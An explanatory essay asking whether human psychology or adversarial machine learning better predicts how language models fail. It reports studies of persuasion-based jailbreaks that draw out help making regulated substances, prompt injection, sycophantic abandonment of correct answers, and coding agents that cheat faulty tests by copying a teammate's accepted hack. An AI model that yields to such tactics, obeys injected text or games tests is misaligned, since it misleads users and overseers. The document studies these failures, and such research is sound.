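# Do human psychology or adversarial machine learning better predict how language models fail?

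## What does each framing say, and how could one predict better than the other?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write text, and when connected to other software they can also send email or edit files. They fail in ways ordinary programs do not. A model may answer a question correctly and then drop the answer because the user objects. It may carry out an instruction that a stranger planted in a web page, or change its answer after a trivial rewording of the question.

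The anthropomorphic framing explains language models' failures in terms of human character and belief, describing a model as gullible, suggestible or eager to please. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) define anthropomorphism as attributing human-like properties, including mental states and intentions, to things that are not human. The adversarial machine learning (ML) framing treats a failure as an adversarial example, which is an input with a small change that causes an error, or as an effect of distribution shift, a mismatch between training data and use.

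The framing affects how developers try to prevent failures. A developer who thinks of the model as a gullible clerk warns it about swindlers in its instructions. One who thinks of it as a brittle pattern-matcher collects more training examples or cuts the model off from anything an attacker could exploit. Each framing therefore implies predictions that experiments can test.

### From training data to one stream of text

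The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) gives a minimal account of how language models work in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. Formally, it lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over a very large body of text, where xₜ is the token at position t. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may give the answer or continue with more questions, as in an exam paper.

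Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train it on curated pairs of instructions and responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's responses, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Lin argues that both steps change the weights that hold the model's knowledge, so post-training is not, as commonly pictured, a removable safety filter on a neutral core. If raters tend to like agreement, training also builds a habit of agreeing into those weights.

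Developers then freeze the weights, so nothing a user types changes them. For each reply, the surrounding software combines the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any fetched documents and any tool outputs into one sequence, called the context. The model returns probabilities for the next token, a decoding rule picks a token, the software appends it to the context, and this repeats until the reply is complete. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, describes the assembly as "gluing together trusted instructions and untrusted input". Developers insert markers to show whose text is whose, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence. A shop assistant can see whether the boss or a stranger is talking, but a model can tell them apart only by patterns in the text.

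### Gullibility, credulity and suggestibility in people

Psychologists separate three words that writers on AI often use interchangeably.

Gullibility is a lasting tendency to fall for deception despite warning signs. In *I should have known better*, Teunisse, Case and colleagues (2020) built a 12-item questionnaire to measure it, and their analyses split the trait into persuadability and insensitivity to cues of untrustworthiness. They found that gullibility is distinct from trust, since a trusting person who notices the warning signs is not gullible. To check the scale against real life, they gave it to scam victims and members of the Skeptics Society.

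Calling a person gullible can also help predict what they will do. In *Gotcha! Behavioural validation of the Gullibility Scale*, George, Teunisse and Case (2020) gave the questionnaire to 219 psychology students and sent them simulated phishing emails six weeks later. The students who clicked on a link had scored significantly higher than those who did not. This is a difference between group averages, so the scores could still mispredict many individuals. But the study did test a prediction, because the researchers measured the trait first and observed the failure later, on a different task. A claim that a language model is gullible in this sense needs the same kind of evidence.

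Credulity is a readiness to accept claims without adequate evidence. It concerns belief, whereas gullibility usually leads to a foolish act. *Development and validation of a self-report measure of epistemic trust* treats credulity as one of three stances towards what other people tell us, alongside trust and mistrust, and links it to a lack of vigilance and discernment.

In *Epistemic vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people depend heavily on communication, which exposes them to accidental and deliberate misinformation, and that they have a suite of cognitive mechanisms that keep communication advantageous despite this risk. If they are right, credulity is a weakness in a defence that people normally have, and calling a model credulous amounts to claiming that it lacks this defence. One can test that claim by varying how reliable a source is and how plausible its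 statements are, which should change how readily a vigilant reader accepts them but have little effect on a credulous one.

Suggestibility is readiness to change an answer because of a leading question or social pressure. Gísli Gudjonsson, a psychologist who had been a detective in Iceland, created the best-known test of it in 1983, with police interviews in mind. *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* gives the procedure for one version. The examiner reads out a short story, waits 50 minutes, and asks 20 questions, of which 15 are leading and five neutral. One leading question asks whether John grabbed the boy's arm or shoulder. The examiner then tells the participant that some answers were wrong, asks for more accuracy, and puts all the questions again. Two scores matter most:

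- Yield is the number of leading questions whose suggestion the participant accepts in the first round.
- Shift is the number of answers the participant changes after the criticism.

*Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* makes clear that participants receive the criticism however well they did. Shift therefore measures the effect of pressure. If the examiner criticised only wrong answers, changing an answer would often be a sensible correction. The same design suits language models. A false premise in a question tests something like Yield, and asking "are you sure?" when the answer gave no reason for doubt tests something like Shift.

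Yield and Shift don't always change together. In *Reducing interrogative suggestibility*, Szpitalak and Polczyk (2020) tried to strengthen people's reliance on their own memory. Participants wrote down their greatest achievements and then received made-up praise. Praise for their memory lowered both scores, while praise for their independence of judgement lowered only Shift. Szpitalak and Polczyk take this as a sign that the two scores reflect different mechanisms. This is a reason not to treat a model's suggestibility as one quantity, since even in people, reducing one part of it may not reduce the other.

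Gudjonsson and Clark also proposed three conditions for a suggestible response. *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* lists them as uncertainty, trust in the questioner and an expectation of success. Even when all three hold, a person can resist by answering "don't know". The conditions are useful here because an experimenter can manipulate them.

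### Forecasting without deciding what a model believes

One might object that all these words presuppose a mind, and that nobody has shown that language models have one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way round this. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he examined systems whose behaviour one can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He called the method the intentional stance. One treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Freire and colleagues repeat his example of a chess program. It is more practical to predict that the program "wants" to protect its queen than to trace the electronics, and the prediction assumes nothing about an inner life. Stephen Stich's essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes Dennett to the effect that the matter is "settled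 pragmatically", by whether the predictions succeed. (Dennett went further elsewhere and held that any system which the strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. A comparison of forecasts can do without that step.)

Dennett compared this with the design stance, in which one ignores the physical details and predicts that a thing "will behave as it is designed to behave" (quoted in the post *Grokking the Intentional Stance*). People rely on this stance when they use alarm clocks and word processors.

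Neither stance was made to predict failures. The intentional stance treats the model as a rational agent, and a rational agent would not hand over a password because a web page told it to. Calling the model "gullible" corrects the prediction by adding a specific flaw to an otherwise sensible agent, but this helps only as much as the flaw is well described. The design stance assumes that a thing behaves as designed, which is not true of a thing that fails. To predict the failure, someone has to look at how the developers built the model, what data they trained it on, and what form its inputs take, which are the things the adversarial-ML framing examines.

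### Adversarial examples and distribution shift

Let f be a model, x an input and f(x) the output. Let h(x) be the judgement of a competent person about the same input. A change d turns x into an adversarial example when d is small and

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), while h(x + d) = h(x).

The model's output changes while the person's judgement stays the same. Researchers first worked with image classifiers, where x is a grid of pixel values and d can be too faint to see. In text, d is an edit, such as a typing error, a synonym or a different order of the answer options. Readers can see these edits, so "small" means that they would still see the same task. A change that leaves the task the same is called a perturbation, whether or not anyone intends harm.

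The definition gives two quantities that people often confuse: the average failure rate over edits and the worst case. Suppose that a question has 10,000 harmless edits and exactly one of them makes the model err. Ordinary variation in wording samples the average failure rate, which is 0.01 per cent and would satisfy most users. An attacker who can keep trying cares only about the worst case, and searches for the one edit on which the model is certain to fail.

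The condition on h separates the framings more sharply than anything else in the definition, because a persuasive text that changes a person's mind as well as a model's output is not an adversarial example. Where failures are psychological, texts that sway people should also sway models, but where they are adversarial, much of what sways a model should have no effect on people or seem like gibberish to them.

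Distribution shift can cause failures without an attacker. It occurs when the distribution of inputs and correct outputs in use differs from the one in training. Training reduces the average error on the training distribution, but this does not guarantee low error in use. For example, a model post-trained mainly on short English exchanges may do worse in a conversation of two hundred turns, or in Welsh.

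This idea is weak because it can be made to fit almost any failure. Outsiders seldom see the training data, so anyone can call an input unusual once it has caused a failure. Saying that a model complied because it is gullible is circular in the same way if its compliance is the only evidence that it is gullible. To avoid this circularity, researchers must measure how rare the input is, or how gullible the model is, before looking at the failure.

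Security researchers have added terms for hostile inputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model obeys as if its user or developer had written it. Transfer occurs when an input found to work on one model also works on another.

### Who calls models gullible, and why

Willison, who coined the term prompt injection in September 2022, has also done much to popularize describing models as gullible. In October 2023 people showed that OpenAI's GPT-4V would follow instructions written inside an image. Willison (2023), in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*, argues that this happens because models have only their training data and the text we feed them, and they follow whatever instructions that text contains. He says "we need them to stay gullible" because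 following instructions is what makes them useful. His argument is more about design than character. It implies that making models generally reluctant to follow instructions would make them less useful, and that a real fix would have to distinguish legitimate instructions from illegitimate ones.

Seven months later Willison used "gullibility" for a different failure. Google had begun to put AI-written summaries above its search results, and some repeated jokes from Reddit and articles from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. "Gullibility is a fundamental trait of all LLMs," Willison (2024) wrote in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*. In psychologists' terms, the summaries showed credulity, the acceptance of a false claim, whereas the images of 2023 had produced obedience to a command. A model could be prone to one and resistant to the other. The press has also used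 the word for obedience. *The Economist*, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, illustrated "the gullibility of LLMs" with the case of DPD, a logistics firm that switched off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers found that it would swear on command.

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's site, makes the fullest case for the anthropomorphic framing. It compares a model to a drive-through worker whom a customer tells to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash drawer. The worker has instincts about risk, a feel for social norms, training in procedures, and an "interruption reflex" that makes people stop when something feels off. The essay argues that models reduce these layers of context to similarity between texts, and that developers have trained them to please and to give an answer where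 a worker would ask the manager. It concludes that current models are "far more gullible than people" and fall for flattery, appeals to groupthink and false urgency that would not fool a third-grader.

Those three tricks make the essay's claim testable, but its human baseline is weaker. The essay also describes a caller in the 1990s and 2000s who posed as a police officer and, over long phone calls, persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search employees. Restaurant staff resist crude requests but sometimes give in to patient ones, so the claim that models are "more gullible than people" needs a measured comparison on the same trick. One of the essay's explanations, that training aims at the average case and neglects extreme outliers, also belongs to the machine learning framing, because it describes distribution shift.

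The software engineer Steve Newman, who called models gullible in a 2024 blog post, also used both the psychological and the adversarial vocabulary. The two are compatible, because a model might have picked up a habit of deference from human raters and also break on strange strings. Experiments can compare the predictions that each vocabulary yields on its own.

### Four tests of a framing

A framing that predicts well should answer four questions before the results are in.

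- Which inputs fail? A useful answer names a feature that an experimenter can vary, such as the status of the speaker or the rarity of the topic, and picks out the inputs on which the model will hold firm as well as those on which it will not.
- Which models fail? If gullibility is a trait, a model that ranks as gullible on one test should rank so on others. If failures come from training data and architecture, models with similar origins should fail on the same inputs.
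- By how much? The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after a challenge or suggestion.
- Which remedy works? A warning, more training examples and a restriction on what the model can do are different bets about the cause.

The rate at which a model changes its answers after an objection needs a baseline, because decoding usually involves chance and the model may change an answer when it is simply asked the same question again. If a model changes 30 per cent of its answers after an objection and 12 per cent after a neutral repetition of the question, the objection accounts for 18 percentage points.

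How much a result favors one framing over the other depends on the ratio P(result | anthropomorphic framing) / P(result | adversarial-ML framing). Even a striking result has a ratio near 1 if both framings predict it. For example, both predict that some prompts will fool a model, so finding such prompts does not help us choose between them. Explaining a failure afterwards does not count as evidence either, because both vocabularies are flexible enough to describe any failure.

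### A user who insists on a wrong answer

Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and the user insists that the capital is Sydney. If the model gives up its correct answer, it shows the plainest form of sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with or accommodation of a user.

We can model the switch with two numbers. The gap is the lead of the model's own answer before the objection, log p(Canberra) − log p(Sydney). The push is the amount by which the objection reduces that lead. If the model gives the more probable answer, it switches when the push exceeds the gap. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the gap is about 2.2, using natural logarithms. On an obscure question with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it is about 0.4, so a push of 1 would change the model's answer there but not in the first case. Both framings are compatible with this arithmetic, but they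 differ on what determines the size of the push.

Someone who reasons from human suggestibility expects a model's suggestibility to depend on the social situation. An objection from a professor of geography should change the model's answer more often than one from a child, and an objection from the user more often than the same sentence in an old document. Criticism should have an effect even when the user suggests no other answer, as in the second round of Gudjonsson's test. Post-trained assistants should switch answers more than their base models, since raters taught them to please. A model that gives way about Canberra should also give way about medicine and arithmetic. By analogy with Szpitalak and Polczyk's participants, a model that has just read praise for the accuracy of its past answers should hold on to more of them.

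Reasoning from adversarial examples and distribution shift instead suggests that the effect of a user's objection should depend on its text. The word "Sydney" in the context may make "Sydney" more likely in the reply even if no one has proposed it as the answer, so a stray mention could have part of the effect of an objection. Two objections that any person would treat as equivalent may differ widely in effect, and an edit with no social meaning, such as reordering the options, may flip as many answers as an angry user does. Models with similar training data should fail on the same questions. Further training on such exchanges should lower the flip rate for similar wordings but leave models vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. Under this framing, praise is simply more text, and no one could predict which way it will shift the answer.

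Neither framing can give a numerical estimate of the size of an effect without measurements on the model in question. Before then, psychology predicts only an order (the professor above the child), and machine learning predicts only a trend (more failures on rarer topics).

An early experiment produced a result that fits both framings. The University of Arizona news release *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* reports that researchers exposed seven older models to repeated false statements. ChatGPT 3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics. The release attributes this to thinner training data, in line with the adversarial-ML framing. But uncertainty is also one of Gudjonsson and Clark's conditions for a suggestible response, and people too are easier to sway on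 subjects they know little about. In the terms above, obscure topics have small gaps, and a small gap makes a switch more likely whatever the push consists of. To tell the framings apart, an experimenter would have to hold the gap fixed and vary the speaker and the wording separately.

The release also ranks DeepSeek, a Chinese model, as the most persuadable of the seven, but attributes this mostly to sarcastic answers that the researchers could not interpret reliably. The model was therefore labeled persuadable largely because its answers were hard to score.

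The same reasoning extends to other kinds of failure. The forecasts below are the ones on which the two framings differ most.

| Evidence | Forecast from human psychology | Forecast from adversarial machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion techniques | Techniques that sway people sway models, in roughly the same order of strength | Effects vary with wording and model, and senseless text can work as well as a good argument |
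| Dropping a correct answer | The flip rate depends on who objects and how forcefully | The flip rate depends on which words are in the context, whoever wrote them |
| Consistency across tests | A model that is gullible on one test is gullible on the others | Scores on different tests agree little unless the inputs are alike |
| Harmless changes of wording | Small effects, since the meaning is the same | Effects comparable to those of social pressure |
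| Transfer of jailbreaks | What works on one model works on others if people would find it persuasive | Transfer follows similarity of training and internal structure |
| Prompt injection | Warnings and training in suspicion help | Warnings fail under determined search; separating or restricting untrusted text helps |

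## Do persuasion techniques that work on people also work on language models?

If human psychology predicts how models fail, tactics that sway people should also sway models, in roughly the same order of strength. The largest test of this idea comes from the Wharton School. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested the seven principles in *Influence*, a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who co-wrote the paper. According to the book, people defer to authority, favour those they like, return favours (reciprocity) and are partial to those who share their identity (unity). They also follow what others do (social proof), want what is running out (scarcity) and act in line with what they have already agreed to (commitment).

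### The Wharton experiments

The researchers tested three models that reason in writing before they answer: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Six requests each asked for help making a different regulated substance. To avoid picking convenient examples, the researchers grouped the substances on US government lists by type and ran a pilot. They then drew one substance from each group, using only those that the models neither always refused nor always helped make.

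For each principle, the researchers wrote a pair of prompts, one that used the principle and a control of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination, 126,000 in total. Another language model graded each reply as no, partial or full compliance, and its grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters.

Compliance averaged 35.3 per cent with the control prompts and 51.3 per cent with the persuasive ones. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant.

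The team's preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), used 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older model that does not reason before answering. The researchers asked it either to insult the user or to help make a restricted substance, and persuasion raised compliance from 33.4 to 72.1 per cent. The table gives the rates for each principle. The 2026 figures pool all models and requests, and the 2025 figures are for the insult only.

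| Principle | 2026: control | 2026: persuasive | Rise (points) | 2025: control | 2025: persuasive | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 19% | 100% | 81 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2% | 47% | 45 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 32% | 72% | 40 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 13% | 85% | 72 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | 28% | 50% | 22 |
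| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 12% | 23% | 11 |

The average rise shrank from about 39 points to 16. Meincke and colleagues attribute the difference to the older model's small size and lack of reasoning, and to the easier request. The newer models sometimes detected the tactic, and one wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". People also resist tactics they recognise. But the two studies used different models, requests and prompts, so comparing them cannot show how much of the resistance comes from reasoning.

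The researchers call these responses "parahuman", meaning that they resemble human responses, but the term doesn't imply any inner experience. They conclude that the vulnerability is "sociological, not technical".

### How much the neutral wording mattered

The direction of the results supports that conclusion. Human psychology predicted a rise under every principle, whereas the adversarial-ML framing gave no reason to expect a rise in all 21 cases. The sizes of the rises fit the psychological account less well than their direction does.

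Compliance with the control prompts, which left out the principle under test, ranged from 19 per cent for the liking control to 57 per cent for the social-proof control, even though the six requests and three models were the same. That 38-point spread is larger than the biggest effect of persuasion.

In the published example, the control for commitment is the bare question, and compliance with that control was 47 per cent. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all produced lower compliance. An expert's name raised compliance compared with a stranger's in the same scene, but adding the scene seems to have lowered compliance by more than the expert's name raised it.

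In the persuasive version of social proof in the preliminary study, the user told the model that 92 per cent of other models had agreed to give the insult. In the control, the figure was 8 per cent, which should discourage compliance according to Cialdini's principle. Yet GPT-4o mini complied with the control 90 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 32 per cent for the other six controls. Something both versions shared, perhaps their mention of a study, must have caused most of the compliance.

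Scarcity fell from the second-strongest principle to one of the weaker ones when the researchers put the deadline in a machine-readable request instead of a chat message. Meincke and colleagues warn that effects varied substantially with the wording of each principle and that their figures are not a ranking of the principles. The two studies therefore cannot confirm the predicted order of strength.

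Liking and reciprocity, which rely on praise and favours, had the least effect in 2026, although they are the most personal of the techniques. Unity, which is also personal, had much more effect. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with one request 6 per cent of the time when a stranger asked and 66 per cent when a sister did. The difference may arise because a relative, a respected scientist or a common practice gives some evidence that a request is legitimate, whereas flattery gives none. The models would then be responding to information about risk as well as to social pressure, but the Wharton prompts do not separate the two effects.

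### Commitment and the model's own earlier answer

Commitment had the largest effect in both studies. In people, the principle relies on a desire to be consistent. The Wharton prompt begins with a milder, related request, so the context already contains a full, compliant answer before the real request is made. A program that predicts the next token would tend to continue that pattern even without any desire for consistency.

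The door-in-the-face technique can help distinguish these explanations because it leaves a refusal in the context. Salespeople and fundraisers sometimes use it by asking for far too much, accepting the refusal and then asking for what they wanted. In the original 1975 field experiment, compliance with the smaller request rose from 16.7 to 50 per cent. A model that responds as people do should be more likely to agree to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, while a model that repeats its previous turn should refuse again.

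Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the door-in-the-face technique on nine models. Each of 60 questions asked for a negative opinion about one institution, and the larger request asked for a ranking of all institutions of that kind, presented as objective truth. After refusing the ranking, Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller question 65.8 per cent of the time, against 29.3 per cent when asked directly. Three other Anthropic models also became more willing. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro became less willing, by 15.5 to 23 percentage points, and the remaining two showed no clear change, so neither forecast holds for models in general.

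In Jordan's control conditions, retreating from a larger version of the same request worked better on all nine models than making the request after the model had refused something unrelated. The concession itself therefore has some effect, as it does in people. But having the model answer a harmless question first lowered compliance by an average of 17.8 points, which no principle of persuasion would predict.

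Jordan suggests that a model continues the policy stated in its previous turn. A model that has declined to rank and denounce institutions can still offer a modest opinion without contradicting itself, but one that has declined to write instructions would contradict itself by writing a smaller set. Consistent with this, the technique gave no model a significant gain on refusals drawn from public benchmarks, most of which concerned usable content such as code or instructions. On those refusals, Opus 5 became less willing by 13.3 points.

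The Wharton team and Jordan both tested GPT-5 mini. Placing a scripted compliant answer in the model's context raised the share of requests it did not refuse from 32.7 to 65.8 per cent. A real refusal by the model, followed by a concession, produced a rise of only 5.2 points, which was not significant. For this model at least, the results suggest that it continues the pattern in its context rather than responding to a sequence of requests as people generally do.

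### Assistants as learned characters

Meincke and colleagues are not certain why persuasion works on language models, but they think training is the most plausible explanation. On this account, models learn from text in which people defer to experts, return favours and treat insiders leniently, so they learn which responses usually follow such cues. Human raters then strengthen this tendency by rewarding polite and cooperative replies.

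Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, give a more detailed account of this kind in *The Persona Selection Model*. Predicting a novel or a forum thread requires some model of the people in it, so in their account pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and the user talks to something that resembles a character in a story the model is writing. They argue that one can reason about this character's psychology even if it is a mistake to attribute beliefs to the model itself.

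Their evidence comes largely from training experiments with surprising side effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code that nobody had asked for, it began to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly requested insecure code. The difference makes sense if training changes what kind of character the Assistant is, rather than only adding habits, since a person who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious and one who writes insecure code on request is probably not. Other researchers found internal features of a model that are active when people in its training text behave sycophantically. Boosting these features made the Assistant sycophantic too.

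On this account, a character built from human text should respond to experts and relatives as people do, which fits the direction of the Wharton results. The account can also include the rival explanation of commitment, that the model is imitating its context. Marks and colleagues argue that once a reply has begun compliantly, the model infers that the Assistant is most likely complying and continues accordingly. Imitating the context and acting like a person would then be parts of one process, because the context is evidence about the character.

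Marks and colleagues' account alone cannot predict how suggestible an assistant will be, because post-training could select a firm character or a pliable one. They also discuss failures that no human character would show, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or complying after a senseless string of text. They attribute these failures to limited ability or to "bugs" that distort the model's portrayal of the Assistant, and they say they are unsure how complete their account is. To predict failures, the account would need a rule, stated in advance, for which inputs influence the character and which disrupt the portrayal.

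### Persuading models of false claims

The Wharton studies measured compliance. Other experiments measure credulity more directly, by arguing for a false answer and checking whether the model adopts it.

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) asked nine older models multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and safety. When a model answered correctly, they tried to mislead it over three rounds of persuasion. When it answered wrongly, they used the three rounds to give it valid corrections. After each round, they asked the question again but left this check out of the conversation history. They compared six persuasion techniques with simply repeating the target answer.

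On two OpenAI models, simply repeating a rival answer overturned 32 per cent of correct answers. Citing evidence raised this to 41 per cent, and emotional appeals raised it to between 34 and 35 per cent. On seven models whose weights anyone can download, repetition overturned 76 per cent and no technique did better, while emotional appeals overturned 66 per cent. Most of the effect therefore came from asserting the rival answer. Repetition is an old rhetorical device, so this fits human psychology as well. Human psychology less easily explains why adding an argument or an emotional appeal made the assertion less effective on the seven downloadable models.

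Human psychology was a worse predictor in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, where Huang, Kwak and An (2026) subjected six models to up to four rounds of misinformation on 1,236 yes-or-no questions. They varied the source, the style of the message and the instructions about the model's character. Attributing the messages to an authority made Mistral 7B more resistant on questions about hate speech, where it avoided being misled in 75.4 per cent of cases, up from 45.5 per cent. Politeness made Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, more resistant on factual questions. Llama otherwise gave in quickly, with 82.5 per cent of its changes of answer coming in the first round.

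Huang and colleagues also tested a prediction from psychology. Earlier research had found that people who repeatedly express an attitude hold it more firmly, so asking a model to state its confidence with each answer should have increased its resistance to persuasion. Instead, resistance fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o-mini became less resistant by 18.7 points on average, although Mistral 7B became more resistant by 36.3 points on factual questions. Stated confidence tended to fall before a model changed its answer, so it might be useful as a warning sign.

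The researchers then trained each model on 400 conversations in which models had given way. The resistance score rose from 60.1 to 98.6 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 35.7 to 79.3 per cent for Mistral 7B, but only from 13.1 to 13.7 per cent for Llama 3.3-70B. An instruction to keep correct answers in the face of persuasive arguments, much like the warning one would give a gullible person, worked better than training for Llama, raising its score to 39.2 per cent, and nearly as well for GPT-4o-mini, which reached 95 per cent.

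Every argument in those tests was misleading, however, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. To measure how such stubbornness affects a model's response to valid corrections, Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. Before this training, the model dropped 94 per cent of its correct answers on safety questions under misleading persuasion and accepted 72 per cent of valid corrections. After training only to resist persuasion, it dropped just 0.7 per cent of its correct answers but accepted only 1.2 per cent of valid corrections. Training on both misleading persuasion and valid corrections gave a far better result overall, as the model dropped 14 per cent of its correct answers and accepted 70 per cent of valid corrections.

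Balanced training achieved less on knowledge questions. Llama still dropped 74 per cent of its correct answers, down from 97, and accepted 89 per cent of corrections, down from 99. A vigilant reader in Sperber's sense would accept many more valid corrections than false ones. The difference between the two rates was 2 points for the untrained Llama, 16 after balanced training and 34 for GPT-4o, though these figures are rough because the two rates come from different questions (those the model first got wrong and those it got right). They suggest that the untrained Llama was credulous in the strict sense, and that training it only to resist made it stubborn rather than vigilant.

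### Models as judges

A court should be open to argument, so changing one's mind there need not be a failure. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 models or settings of models acted as judge. Each judge saw arguments from two different advocates, assigned to the sides at random. If advocate 1 wins m₁ of n trials and advocate 2 wins m₂, the judge's persuadability is

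|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

The measure of how much the quality of advocacy matters is 0 if it makes no difference and 0.5 if one advocate always wins. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the measure ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, which means the better advocate won 58 to 70 per cent of the time on average. Part of this advantage comes from the substance of the arguments. When an advocate model argued against a copy of itself that had also read a summary of the arguments made in the real case, the informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin.

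Much of the rest had nothing to do with the merit of the arguments. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the verdict in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the judge. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the highest figure, despite having one of the lowest persuadability scores. When given only one side's arguments, it abandoned its initial verdict about 80 per cent of the time. It seemed firm because it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones when given both sides, so its low score was not a sign of independent judgement.

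The one-sided trials also tested the effect of commitment. Suttle and Lillis had each model decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite verdict, with or without its earlier decision in the prompt. A person who has ruled publicly should be harder to persuade. GPT-5.1 on its low reasoning setting fit this pattern, changing its verdict in 6 per cent of cases when the prompt included its earlier decision and 19 per cent when it did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its higher reasoning budget did the opposite, changing its verdict in 55 per cent of cases with the earlier decision and 11 per cent without it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, because including the earlier decision also turns the prompt into a conversation in which a user disagrees with the model.

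### Copying a teammate's cheating

Conformity and imitation of the context usually occur together, because a model that sees what others do also sees text it can continue. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) partly separated the two in 17 experiments on AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and no correct program could pass it. An agent could report the fault or break its instructions by cheating, for instance by making the program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

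Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 luna. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. The rate was 94 per cent when a shared record contained a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work.

Several results suggest conformity, or something close to it, rather than commitment. Adding one line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 per cent, even though the agents saw the same code. After a warning from an honest agent, 20 per cent cheated when the record had no labels, but 82 per cent did when it marked the cheat as accepted. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when it appeared as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. If commitment were the cause, agents should copy their own earlier cheat at least as often as a teammate's.

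Other results are hard to explain as deference to a group. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. A message from the cheater endorsing the method had no effect (53 of 84 agents cheated with it, compared with 54 without it). Agents also copied cheats written by other agents far more often than cheats written by the experimenters (48 times out of 84, compared with 11). A difference that large suggests agents respond to the form of the code, as the adversarial-ML framing would predict, although the experiment does not identify which feature is responsible.

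Vaid suggests that the label acts as permission and that the record supplies a working method where every honest attempt fails. Permission can also come without a group. Agents working alone, with no teammate's code to look at, cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading a single sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. Without that sentence, and with an empty record, they cheated in 4 of 68. Agents that seem to yield to peer pressure may therefore largely be inferring what the checking system rewards.

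Both explanations depend on what is in the context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent respectively. A person who had picked up a bad habit from colleagues would take it to the next job, but most of this effect disappeared when the new agent didn't have the original conversation.

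Not every model cheated when it was shown how to cheat or saw a cheat labeled as approved. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

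## When a model drops a correct answer, is it giving in to a person or reacting to text?

A model that switches from Canberra to Sydney when the user objects looks like a person who dislikes arguments, and the usual explanation is social. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five leading assistants they tested. They also analysed human preference data from Anthropic and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. People sometimes favoured a convincing sycophantic response over a correct one, and so did the preference models that developers train to imitate human ratings. Training that rewards what raters like would therefore reward agreement. This account seemed to fit the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for being too agreeable.

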